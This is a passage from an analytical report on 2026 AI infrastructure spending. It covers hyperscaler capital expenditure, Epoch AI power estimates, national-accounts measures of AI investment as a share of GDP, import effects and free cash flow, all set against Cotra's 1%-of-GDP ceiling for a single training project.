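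At Epoch AI's prices, the three-month cluster would need about 217 GW, including cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30 GW to about 25% of Japan's power supply, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, so the cluster would take roughly as much power as those three countries produce together. It would also be several times larger than all the world's AI data centres combined, since Epoch AI estimates that its 15.7 GW of tracked sites hold about 45% of global AI computing capacity (plausible range 30–78%).

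The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued from 1,246 MW, one site would reach 171 GW in late 2032. The projects that Epoch AI tracks fall behind this trend. The trend would produce a site of about 4 GW by the spring of 2028, when Microsoft's Wisconsin site should have 2.3 GW. However, Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and companies have built working data centres on empty land in less than two years, so a larger site could still open by then.

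## Company accounts: capital expenditure from 2023 to 2026

No company plans to spend as much as 1% of US GDP on capex in 2026, even counting its warehouses, its offices and the computers it rents to customers. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion, or 0.7%. The four hyperscalers together passed 1% in 2025 and expect to reach 2.2–2.3% in 2026.

The table shows capex in billions of dollars. The figures through 2025 come from the companies' filings. The 2026 figures for the four hyperscalers are their latest forecasts, which total $720–740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

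| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| All four (from unrounded figures) | 150 | 245 | 410 | 720–740 |
| All four, as share of US GDP | 0.54% | 0.83% | 1.3% | 2.2–2.3% |
| Oracle (fiscal year ending in May) | 9 | 7 | 21 | about 50 |
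| SpaceX, including xAI | – | – | – | 88 |

The four companies' capex has grown almost fivefold since 2023, while nominal GDP has grown by about 17%. Adding Oracle and SpaceX brings the 2026 total to about $860–880 billion, or 2.6–2.7% of GDP. This total is rougher because Oracle's $50 billion is a forecast from December 2025 for a fiscal year that ended in May 2026. The SpaceX figure comes from the Financial Times, as relayed by the Ukrainian site Finance.ua, and may include spending on rockets and satellites.

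Companies' October forecasts of their capital expenditure have recently been close to what they spent over the full year. In October 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth*, and Meta expected to spend $70–72 billion, according to Insider.gr's *Meta* (2025). Both companies' spending for the year was within about 1% of those ranges.

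Forecasts made earlier in the year have been too low. In January 2026 the four companies' plans totaled a little over $640 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which uses his own estimate for Microsoft. By July the total was $720–745 billion. Part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips were in short supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026).

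By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. That leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. But to meet their individual forecasts, Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion, up from $35 billion in the third quarter, while Amazon would have to cut its spending from more than $75 billion to roughly $45 billion. If Amazon instead spends as much as it did in the third quarter, its total for the year will be about $250 billion, or 0.8% of GDP.

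### Why published totals differ

The Financial Times put the four companies' third-quarter capex at $207 billion, while Fitzgerald counted over $210 billion. The whole difference comes from Amazon, for which the newspaper counted $75.8 billion and Fitzgerald $78.7 billion. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. The lower figure appears to be net of Amazon's proceeds from selling old equipment and incentives from suppliers.

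Amazon's 2025 accounts give four different totals, depending on what one includes:

| Measure of Amazon's capex | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases, minus sales proceeds and incentives | 77.7 | 128.3 |
| Cash purchases before those deductions | 83.0 | 131.8 |
| Cash purchases plus new finance leases | 83.9 | 134.7 |
| All net additions, including equipment not yet paid for | 85.8 | 142.4 |

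The annual capex table uses the net cash measure for Amazon because the company's $220 billion forecast is for "cash CapEx". Amazon's highest capex measure for 2025 is 11% above its lowest, a difference of 0.05% of US GDP.

Differences in fiscal years can produce a larger discrepancy. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, so "2026" can mean the twelve months to June, when its capex was about $145 billion, or the calendar year, for which it forecasts $170 billion. Adding Microsoft's fiscal-year figure to the other companies' calendar-year figures understates the total when spending is growing rapidly.

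Lease classification can change a company's reported capex even when its plans stay the same. American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life, and usually as an operating lease if it covers less. Microsoft leaves operating leases out of capex. A 15-year lease on an asset with a 15-year life would generally be a finance lease, but if the asset's life were 25 years, the lease would cover only 60% of it and would usually be an operating lease.

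In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, which will turn more of its future leases into operating leases. It therefore cut its capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion without changing its plans, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). Under the old assumption, the four companies' combined forecast would be about $15 billion higher. Microsoft's later cut to $170 billion reflected a real fall in expected spending, because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

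Capex therefore leaves out a growing part of the computing capacity these companies control. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed data-centre leases worth $329 billion that have not yet started. That equals about 1% of US GDP, though Microsoft will pay it over many years. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion in total, and it will rent the sites when they are ready. Meta's capex excludes its partners' share of about $33 billion.

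### How much of the spending is for AI

None of the four companies reports AI capex separately. Amazon comes closest, because it reports additions to property for each part of its business. According to Amazon's *Segment Information*, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for 51% of these additions in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. Most of the rest went to retail and logistics, including warehouses.

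In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure, or 65%. Fitzgerald gives its share as over 73%, which doesn't match his own figures. If AWS's share for the whole year is 65–68%, it will receive roughly $145–150 billion of the planned $220 billion.

AWS's capex is only an approximate measure of Amazon's AI spending. It includes equipment for ordinary storage, databases and computing, but leaves out the computing equipment that Amazon assigns to its retail business, which uses AI in its shopping assistant.

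Alphabet's finance chief said the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. She said about 65% of the infrastructure spending went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres. These percentages are split by type of asset, and the same server can answer a search query, play a video or run a chatbot, so the 65% is not an estimate of AI's share.

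A rough estimate is possible from the growth in spending. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that its net purchases of property over the previous twelve months had risen by $94.8 billion, and attributed the increase primarily to AI. Suppose this is true of all four companies and that none of the $150 billion they spent in 2023 was for AI. AI's share of capex in 2026 then depends on how fast their other spending has grown since:

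| Growth of other capex since 2023 | Other capex in 2026 ($ billion) | AI capex in 2026 ($ billion) | AI share of capex | AI capex as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 570–590 | 79–80% | 1.8% |
| 10% a year | 200 | 520–540 | 72–73% | 1.6–1.7% |
| Doubled | 300 | 420–440 | 58–59% | 1.3–1.4% |

The last row is plausible, because Amazon's additions to property outside AWS almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, from $23.5 billion to $45.9 billion. But some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, which makes these shares too low. AI probably accounts for three-fifths to four-fifths of the four companies' capex, which is still more than 1% of US GDP.

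Dividing AI spending between training models and serving customers is harder, because the same machines can do both and a company can change how it uses them after buying them. According to Amazon (2026), its Trainium2 chips handle most of the customer requests on its AI service Bedrock, and Anthropic also uses them to train its Claude models. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company's own applications use the same capacity as its cloud customers, which makes it easier to adjust if demand changes.

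Meta has no large cloud business but still needs much of its equipment for purposes other than training. It told investors that its AI product Muse currently takes a lot of computation to run. Meta also uses its computers to select the posts and advertisements that billions of people see.

The best evidence on the division comes from OpenAI, which used about half of its computation for research and development (R&D) in 2025. At that ratio, the four companies' AI capex for 2026 would include $210–295 billion of equipment for R&D, or 0.6–0.9% of US GDP. The true figure is probably lower, because many cloud customers use AI models without developing any. All of this R&D equipment together would cost less than Cotra's reasoning allows for one project, and it is divided among rival labs that each have several projects.

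### One company compared with the allowance for one project

Cotra reasons that one project could spend up to 1% of GDP a year for five years, which is about $325 billion in 2026. The table compares that amount with each company's planned capex for all purposes.

| Company | Planned capex for 2026 ($ billion) | Share of US GDP | Allowance ÷ capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 0.68% | 1.5 |
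| Alphabet | 195–205 | 0.60–0.63% | 1.6–1.7 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 0.52% | 1.9 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 0.42–0.45% | 2.2–2.4 |
| SpaceX | 88 | 0.27% | 3.7 |
| Oracle | 50 | 0.15% | 6.5 |

Amazon's figure is the closest of these to the allowance, but it overstates what Amazon spends on any one project. Counting only AWS lowers it to about 0.45% of GDP, and AWS rents its machines to many customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which compete with one another.

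The equipment for a single lab can cost much less. Epoch AI estimates that the part of Amazon's New Carlisle site already operating, which only Anthropic uses, cost 0.12% of one year's GDP, and Amazon spread that cost over more than one year.

The allowance also covers five years, while Amazon's capex has been this high for only one. Amazon's capex for all purposes from 2023 to 2026 totals about 1.5% of one year's GDP, whereas a project spending at Cotra's limit would have used 4% over the same four years.

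Alphabet is arguably a better test than Amazon, although its capex is a little lower. It trains its own Gemini models on chips it designs, so more of the process takes place within one company. But Alphabet also uses its equipment for search, YouTube and cloud customers, and has agreed to supply Anthropic with AI chips. To match the allowance, it would have to raise its capex by about 60% and spend all of it on one model and its successors.

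Comparing capex with the allowance can also understate a project's cost. Cotra's project budget includes any computers the company rents, as well as salaries and electricity, which capex mostly leaves out. Alphabet rents some computers because it cannot build data centres fast enough. S&P Global (2026) reports that the company expected the higher cost of renting to reduce its third-quarter profit margin. Adding these costs would bring Alphabet closer to 1% of GDP, but removing its spending on other businesses would probably lower the total by more.

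Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and an increase of about 50% would bring its capex to 1% of GDP. One company's total capex could therefore soon exceed the model's allowance, even if no single project came near it.

### What the AI labs spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so little of their spending counts as capex. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation for 2026, which equals 0.15% of US GDP. Anthropic's third-quarter spending pace of almost $40 billion a year equals 0.12%.

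OpenAI and Anthropic's longer contracts are for much larger sums. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft. These totals cover several years, so they aren't comparable to one year's GDP. OpenAI's original agreement with Amazon, for example, runs for seven years and averages $5.4 billion a year, less than 0.02% of GDP.

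Adding the labs' spending to the hyperscalers' capex counts the same chips twice. Suppose a cloud company builds a $10 billion cluster and a lab rents it for five years at $2.5 billion a year. The lab pays $12.5 billion, of which $10 billion covers the cluster and $2.5 billion covers electricity, other running costs and profit. Adding the cloud company's capex to the lab's rent gives $22.5 billion, which includes the $10 billion for the cluster twice.

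For 2026, adding the two labs' $90 billion to the four companies' capex would raise the total from 2.2–2.3% of GDP to 2.5–2.6%. Part of that $90 billion is rent for machines that other companies own. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at Abilene, and Anthropic uses part of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A total that includes Oracle's and SpaceX's capex already covers those machines, so adding the rent would count them twice too.

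Investments in the labs can lead to triple counting. Amazon says it invested $2.7 billion in Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic spent that money on renting Amazon's computers, a careless total could count it as an investment, as a lab's spending on computation, and as part of the capex that the rent helps to repay.

The cloud companies also rent capacity from one another and from smaller suppliers. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast when outside capacity arrived late, which suggests that it counts some rented equipment as its own capex through finance leases. A supplier that bought the chips would also report capex for them. Adding smaller cloud companies to the hyperscalers' total could therefore count the same chips twice, so it requires checking who their customers are and how those customers account for the leases.

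Alphabet's sales of complete AI systems are an exception. Alphabet records chips it makes for sale as inventory, so a customer that buys them outright can count them as capex without duplicating Alphabet's capex.

The capex of the companies that buy the chips is the best measure of the industry's investment, without counting any chip twice. What the lab pays is a better measure of a project's cost, because the chip owner's capex includes equipment for other customers. OpenAI's estimated spending of $25 billion on R&D computation in 2026 is one-thirteenth of the yearly allowance for a single project, even though it covers all of OpenAI's projects.

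## National accounts: which spending, divided by whose GDP

Published estimates of AI investment in 2026 range from 0.8% to about 2% of US GDP. They differ because analysts disagree about what to count as AI investment, which period to measure, and whether to include spending outside the United States.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives the lowest figure, about 0.8% of GDP for US investment in AI data centres, computers and networking equipment in the first quarter. *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) gives 1.8% for the whole year. In *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo divides all hyperscaler capex by US GDP and gets about 2%. The research firm TS Lombard also gets about 2%, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year,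 Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026).

| Estimate | Spending included | Location | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, AI only | Data-centre buildings, computers and networking for AI | US | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Juniewicz, all computing | The same items for any purpose | US | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related capex of all companies | US | 2026 forecast | 1.8% |
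| TS Lombard, from Roeloffs | AI and data-centre infrastructure | US | 2026 forecast | about 2% |
| Apollo | All hyperscaler capex | Worldwide | 2026 forecast | about 2% |

BEA publishes no figure for AI investment, so analysts estimate it from broader official categories or from company accounts. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe problems with both. The official figures for computers include ordinary office machines, while company capex, as shown above, includes much besides AI and leaves out many leased data centres.

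### How Epoch AI separates AI from other computing

Juniewicz's estimate for Epoch AI relies mainly on official data for investment in computers and peripheral equipment, a category that includes servers and the AI chips inside them. US companies spent $147–160 billion a year on this equipment from 2021 to 2023, $179 billion in 2024, and $271 billion in 2025, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment* (2026). By the same figures, they spent at an annual rate of about $386 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 73% more than a year earlier.

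Epoch AI estimates the AI part by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP to the present and attributing everything above that trend to AI. It then adds the Census Bureau's figure for data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment.

The official category for communications equipment includes too much telecoms and office equipment to show the AI boom clearly, so Epoch AI starts from the sales of Arista, which has 19% of the world market for Ethernet switches in data centres. Dividing Arista's data-centre sales by that share gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of this, or $25 billion, to the United States and adds an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which use a different standard.

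Adding up the published inputs comes close to Juniewicz's total for all computing infrastructure:

| Part | Annual rate ($ billion) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 386 | 1.21% |
| Data-centre construction, April 2026 | 51 | 0.16% |
| Ethernet switches for US data centres | 25 | 0.08% |
| Total, without InfiniBand | 462 | 1.45% |

The construction figure comes from Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026). The shares are percentages of first-quarter GDP, estimated at about $31.9 trillion from the second-quarter level and growth rate in FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*.

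An AI share of 0.8% of GDP is about $255 billion a year. If all the construction and networking is for AI, then about $180 billion of the $386 billion spent on computers must be above the trend. Using computers' 2023 share of GDP, 0.54%, as the baseline instead would raise the AI total only slightly, from 0.8% to about 0.9%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the part above the trend may include some growth in ordinary business computing. That part could also understate AI spending, because companies may have cut other computer purchases to pay for AI. As a check, Epoch AI found that computer investment since mid-2023 has risen closely in line with net imports of AI chips and with Nvidia's sales to American customers.

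The estimate leaves out software and power plants. Its construction figure covers only the building "shells", not the servers inside them (Axios, 2026). Construction had reached an annual rate of more than $75 billion by July, about 0.2% of GDP. Part of the rise since April may reflect revised data rather than more building. The Census Bureau revised its earlier construction data when it released the May figures, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

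The first quarter will probably be the lowest of the year. If computer investment grows by 10–15% a quarter for the rest of 2026, and construction averages $65 billion, the full-year AI share will be about 1%. Timing therefore explains roughly a fifth of the gap between Epoch AI's 0.8% and Goldman Sachs's 1.8%.

Investment in all information-processing equipment and software, a much broader official category, gives a higher share than any of the published estimates. It ran at $1,562 billion a year in the first quarter, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026), or 4.9% of GDP. Companies would have bought much of this software and equipment without the AI boom.

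### How Goldman Sachs reaches $581 billion

Goldman Sachs started from analysts' average forecast of $794 billion for US hyperscalers' capex in 2026. It subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, because its analysts believe that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then added AI spending by other companies, including private companies and companies in Asia. For private AI companies it counted all capex, and for less specialised companies only the amount above their 2022 level. Where possible, it left out finance leases, since another company may already have reported buying the same hardware.

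This gives about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide. Goldman Sachs used the announced locations of new projects to estimate that $581 billion of it will be in the United States. The hyperscaler forecast is therefore about $200 billion below the worldwide figure and about $200 billion above the US figure.

Two cross-checks give almost the same results. One compares actual and currently forecast profits at listed companies that supply the AI buildout with what analysts projected in 2022. The other measures the increase in AI-related investment in official US data, then uses trade data to estimate investment in other countries. Each suggests about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States.

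The agreement supports the estimated size of the increase since 2022, but it is little evidence of how much of that increase is for AI, because all three methods attribute growth since 2022 to AI. Some of that growth was for other things, such as the rise of about $22 billion in Amazon's yearly spending outside its cloud division. Removing errors of that size would still leave most of the $581 billion. Where the money is spent is harder to check, because Goldman Sachs had to assume that most other companies divide their projects between countries much as the hyperscalers do.

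Goldman Sachs also publishes a running estimate based on the national accounts, which is easier to compare with Epoch AI's. *AI productivity boom commences* (Llewellyn-Smith, 2026) reports that AI-related investment in hardware and software in the last quarter of 2025 was $360 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 1.1% of GDP. Epoch AI's figure is lower even though it covers the following quarter, most likely because it excludes software.

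This running estimate would have to grow by about 20% every quarter to average $581 billion over 2026. That is the top of the range for 2025, when computer investment grew by 11–20% a quarter, according to BEA. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in all information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% after inflation, or about 8% in the quarter, by the first official estimate in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The categories differ, and the 37.4% excludes price increases, but the slower growth is a reason to treat 1.8% as a little high for the national accounts.

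These shares go out of date quickly. In October 2025 Goldman Sachs put AI capex at less than 1% of US GDP, according to investingLive (2025).

### Worldwide spending and one country's GDP

Apollo gets its 2%, the simplest of the estimates, by dividing $646 billion of planned hyperscaler capex by US GDP. That capex includes warehouses, offices and data centres in other countries. Apollo uses the figure to show how large the sum is, alongside comparisons with the US defence budget and Sweden's GDP. The mismatch between this spending and US GDP matters only if readers take the 2% as AI's share of the American economy.

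The number is also out of date. Edwards (2026) was already quoting it in February, in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*. The four hyperscalers have since raised their planned spending to $720–740 billion, so the same method now gives 2.2–2.3% of GDP.

TS Lombard and Goldman Sachs give similar figures for AI investment in the United States but differ widely on the rest of the world. TS Lombard puts the American share at more than 80% of a world total of $800 billion, while Goldman Sachs's figures imply 58% of $1 trillion. That makes American spending about $640 billion and $581 billion, respectively. For the rest of the world, TS Lombard has less than $160 billion and Goldman Sachs about $420 billion.

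Other evidence is consistent with a large foreign share. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that most estimates place about half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States. It also quotes Microsoft's president as saying that "more than half" of the company's $80 billion data-centre budget for fiscal 2025 would be spent in the United States. The 70% that Epoch AI uses for networking is its approximation of the American share of hyperscaler capex.

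If 70% of the four companies' capex is in the United States, their American spending in 2026 will be $504–518 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. If AI accounts for 60–80% of that, as estimated above from the growth in capex, American AI spending will be $300–410 billion, or 0.9–1.3% of GDP. Counting only American AI spending therefore reduces the original 2.2–2.3% by about half. Goldman Sachs's 1.8% is higher partly because it also includes spending by many other companies.

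Mixing quarterly and annual figures can cause a larger error than any of these choices. The four hyperscalers and Oracle spent about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein 2026) puts this at about 2% of that quarter's GDP. BEA reports quarterly GDP at an annual rate, in this case $31.9 trillion, so the correct denominator is a quarter of that, or about $8 trillion. Dividing by the full $31.9 trillion would give less than 0.5%.

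### Why the ratio is not a share of output

GDP measures what a country produces, while investment measures what its companies buy, including from abroad. The national accounts reconcile the two by subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers from a factory in Mexico and pays American workers $20 million to build a hall and install them. Investment rises by $120 million and imports by $100 million, so US GDP rises by $20 million. A ratio of AI investment to GDP includes the whole $120 million. A small country that imported enough servers could have a ratio above 100%, which is impossible for a share of output.

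Subtracting imports removes foreign-made goods that the investment figure includes, so it doesn't mean that foreign servers shrink the American economy.

Imports make up much of the AI buildout. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and many of the servers are assembled abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues found that imports of computers and parts were worth more than half of US investment in information-processing equipment. Server imports nearly doubled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who found that AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025.

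The official data may understate American production. The price of an imported server includes the profit that Nvidia earns for designing the chips. If statisticians do not record that income as an American export of services, the full price of the server counts as foreign output. Bernstein puts Nvidia's profit at 29% of the cost of a data centre, so the missing amount could be large.

Investment is also only part of what AI adds to GDP, because companies sell computing services from finished data centres. Sales to consumers, governments and foreign customers add to GDP directly, but sales to other American businesses usually do not, because the prices of those businesses' products already include the cost.

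Carpinelli and colleagues think that a new AI data centre's yearly revenue could roughly equal its construction cost. They estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and that cloud companies charge $6.6–10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, or about $10–16 per chip-hour. Large customers with long contracts can expect to pay less. At the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour, Colossus 2 would bring in about $26 billion a year and take nearly two years to recover its $47 billion cost, not counting electricity.

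### Large spending with little growth

Investment can be a large share of GDP and contribute nothing to growth, because growth depends on the change in spending:

Contribution to GDP growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous period × growth rate of spending after inflation

If AI investment equals 2% of GDP and does not grow, it contributes nothing to GDP growth. If it grows by 50% in a year, it adds one percentage point. But if four-fifths of the additional equipment is imported, the net contribution is 0.2 points.

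Soto and colleagues apply this formula to software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They subtract the effect of net computer imports, which they scale down because households also buy foreign computers. Carpinelli and colleagues make a similar calculation for 2025 using the broad category of information-processing equipment and software. The table combines their results with the Federal Reserve economists' figures for the next two quarters, as Axios reported them.

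| Quarter | GDP growth (annual rate) | Contribution before imports (points) | Contribution after imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.6% | more than 1 | almost 0.3 |
| 2025, second | 3.8% | – | 0.6 |
| 2025, third | 4.3% | – | 0.2 |
| 2025, fourth | – | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2026, first | 2.1% | 1.18 | 0.73 |

Imports offset about four-fifths of investment's contribution in the last quarter of 2025 but less than two-fifths in the first quarter of 2026, so no fixed percentage can be subtracted from an investment figure to find its effect on American output.

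Analysts publicly disagreed about how much AI contributed to growth in 2025, mostly because some subtracted imports and others did not. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that 92% of growth from January to June came from investment in software and computing equipment, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year, according to Gizmodo (2026). Carpinelli and colleagues describe Furman's 92% as a share of the increase in demand, which includes demand for foreign goods.

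The economic analyst Joseph Politano attributed about 0.2 points of the year's 2.2% growth to AI after allowing for imports (Tom's Hardware). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated 0.97 points for the first three quarters (CFO Dive, 2026), close to what other economists get before subtracting imports.

In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton wrote that AI investment again made a big contribution in 2026, but that imports reduced its net effect on GDP. BEA later raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first estimated.

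### The ratio that matches the 2020 model

National accounts also count a training run separately from the computers it uses. Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of OpenAI training a model on Amazon's cloud. If OpenAI records the cloud bill as research and development, that spending counts as investment in intellectual property, while Amazon's servers count as investment in equipment.

The accounts therefore count the same chips twice, once when Amazon buys them and again, gradually, in the cost of the research they make possible. This is normal for *gross* domestic product, which does not subtract depreciation. But it means that neither Epoch AI's figure nor Goldman Sachs's has a component comparable to Cotra's ceiling. The closest official category is research and development, and BEA does not report AI training separately within it.

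The table shows four kinds of spending in 2026 as shares of US GDP ($32.5 trillion) and world GDP ($123.6 trillion). For the cost of the largest training run, it uses the rough range derived above from OpenAI's computing budget.

| Spending in 2026 | $ billion | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four hyperscalers, all purposes, worldwide | 720–740 | 2.2–2.3% | 0.6% |
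| AI investment by all companies, worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | about 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| AI investment by all companies, in the US (Goldman Sachs) | 581 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Largest final training run | 1.1–5.7 | 0.003–0.02% (matches the 2020 model) | 0.001–0.005% |

Only the largest training run divided by US GDP matches the definition in the 2020 model. The other three amounts all exceed 1% of US GDP but are below 1% of world GDP. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at 0.9% of world GDP, slightly more than the table does. Its unrounded total may be nearer $1.1 trillion, or it may use a lower figure for world GDP.

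To measure the share of an economy's resources that goes into AI, spending and GDP should cover the same territory. The 1.8% figure for the United States and the 0.8–0.9% figure for the world are therefore sensible, but the 3.1% figure divides the whole world's spending by one country's GDP.

Cotra's ceiling limits what one developer can afford to spend on a training run, wherever the run takes place. Correcting for imports and location therefore changes estimates of how AI investment affects the US economy, but not the cost of a training run as a share of the ceiling.

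## Cash flow, credit and supply: which limit is reached first

In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent more on capex than their businesses generated in cash, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Their capex was then running at about 2.2% of US GDP. Since then, they have had to pay for part of their expansion with savings, loans or new shares.

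Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP concerns the share of output a society would give up for one AI project. A company can spend only what it earns, what it has saved and what investors will provide. That limit has no fixed relation to Cotra's ceiling, and it covers everything the company builds, not just one training run. A shortage of chips or electricity can also limit spending even when money is plentiful.

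### From profit to free cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in, after wages, suppliers and taxes but before investment. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow:

Free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex

Alphabet made a large profit in the third quarter of 2026 and still had negative free cash flow. The figures come from Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, except the remainder:

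| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Depreciation of equipment | +8.4 |
| Staff pay in the form of shares | +8.6 |
| Losses on investments in other companies | +9.0 |
| Other adjustments (the remainder) | +7.2 |
| Cash absorbed by inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items | −17.4 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 |
| Capex | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 |

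Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, so Alphabet deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit for the quarter, mostly on equipment it already had. It has already paid the $51.4 billion for new equipment, but that spending will reduce its profits in later years.

A year earlier Alphabet had operating cash flow of $48.4 billion, capex of $24.0 billion and free cash flow of $24.5 billion. Free cash flow has since fallen by $33.5 billion, with higher capex accounting for $27.4 billion of the fall and lower operating cash flow for $6.1 billion.

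Some of the fall may be temporary. Inventory, unpaid bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion this time, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If they had added $3.8 billion again, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion.

Cash spent on inventory may take longer to recover, because the inventory includes AI systems that Alphabet makes for sale. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet's finance chief warned that stocks of these systems would put further pressure on free cash flow, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

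### The third quarter of 2026

Three of the four hyperscalers had negative free cash flow in the quarter:

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2025 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Capex, Q3 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 1 | −33.5 | 75.8 |
| Alphabet | 24.5 | −9.1 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 10.6 | −2.1 | 35 |
| Microsoft | about 26 | 18.6 | 45.2 |
| All four | about 62 | −26 | 207 |

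The 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by Finance.ua. Amazon's 2025 figure is the newspaper's combined total for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta minus the figures for Alphabet and Meta, and Microsoft's is calculated from a reported fall of 27.4%. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which its free cash flow does not subtract in full, so adding capex to free cash flow overstates its operating cash flow.

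Oracle's free cash flow was also negative in its most recent quarter, at −$5.4 billion, bringing the total for the five companies to −$31.5 billion. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) reports a consistent estimate from Binance Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, of $230 billion in capex against $199 billion in operating cash flow.

A single quarter can exaggerate the cash shortfall at a retailer such as Amazon, which takes in a lot of cash during the holidays. Amazon reports a free cash flow deficit of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, compared with a surplus of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its operating cash flow was about $54 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If it only matches that in the last quarter of 2026 and keeps to its capex forecast, which leaves roughly $45 billion to spend, its free cash flow for that quarter will be positive. It will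 be about $20 billion short if it spends as much as it did in the third quarter.

Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow and spent $556.9 billion on capex, according to a Reuters tally reported by the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). The $14 billion deficit was the first in a series that begins in 2011, and compares with a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Operating cash flow grew 29% year over year, but capex doubled.

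These comparisons should use figures that cover the same period. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) cites figures from the research firm GlobalData that seem to compare nine months for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta with one quarter for Microsoft and Oracle.

### How the companies fill the gap

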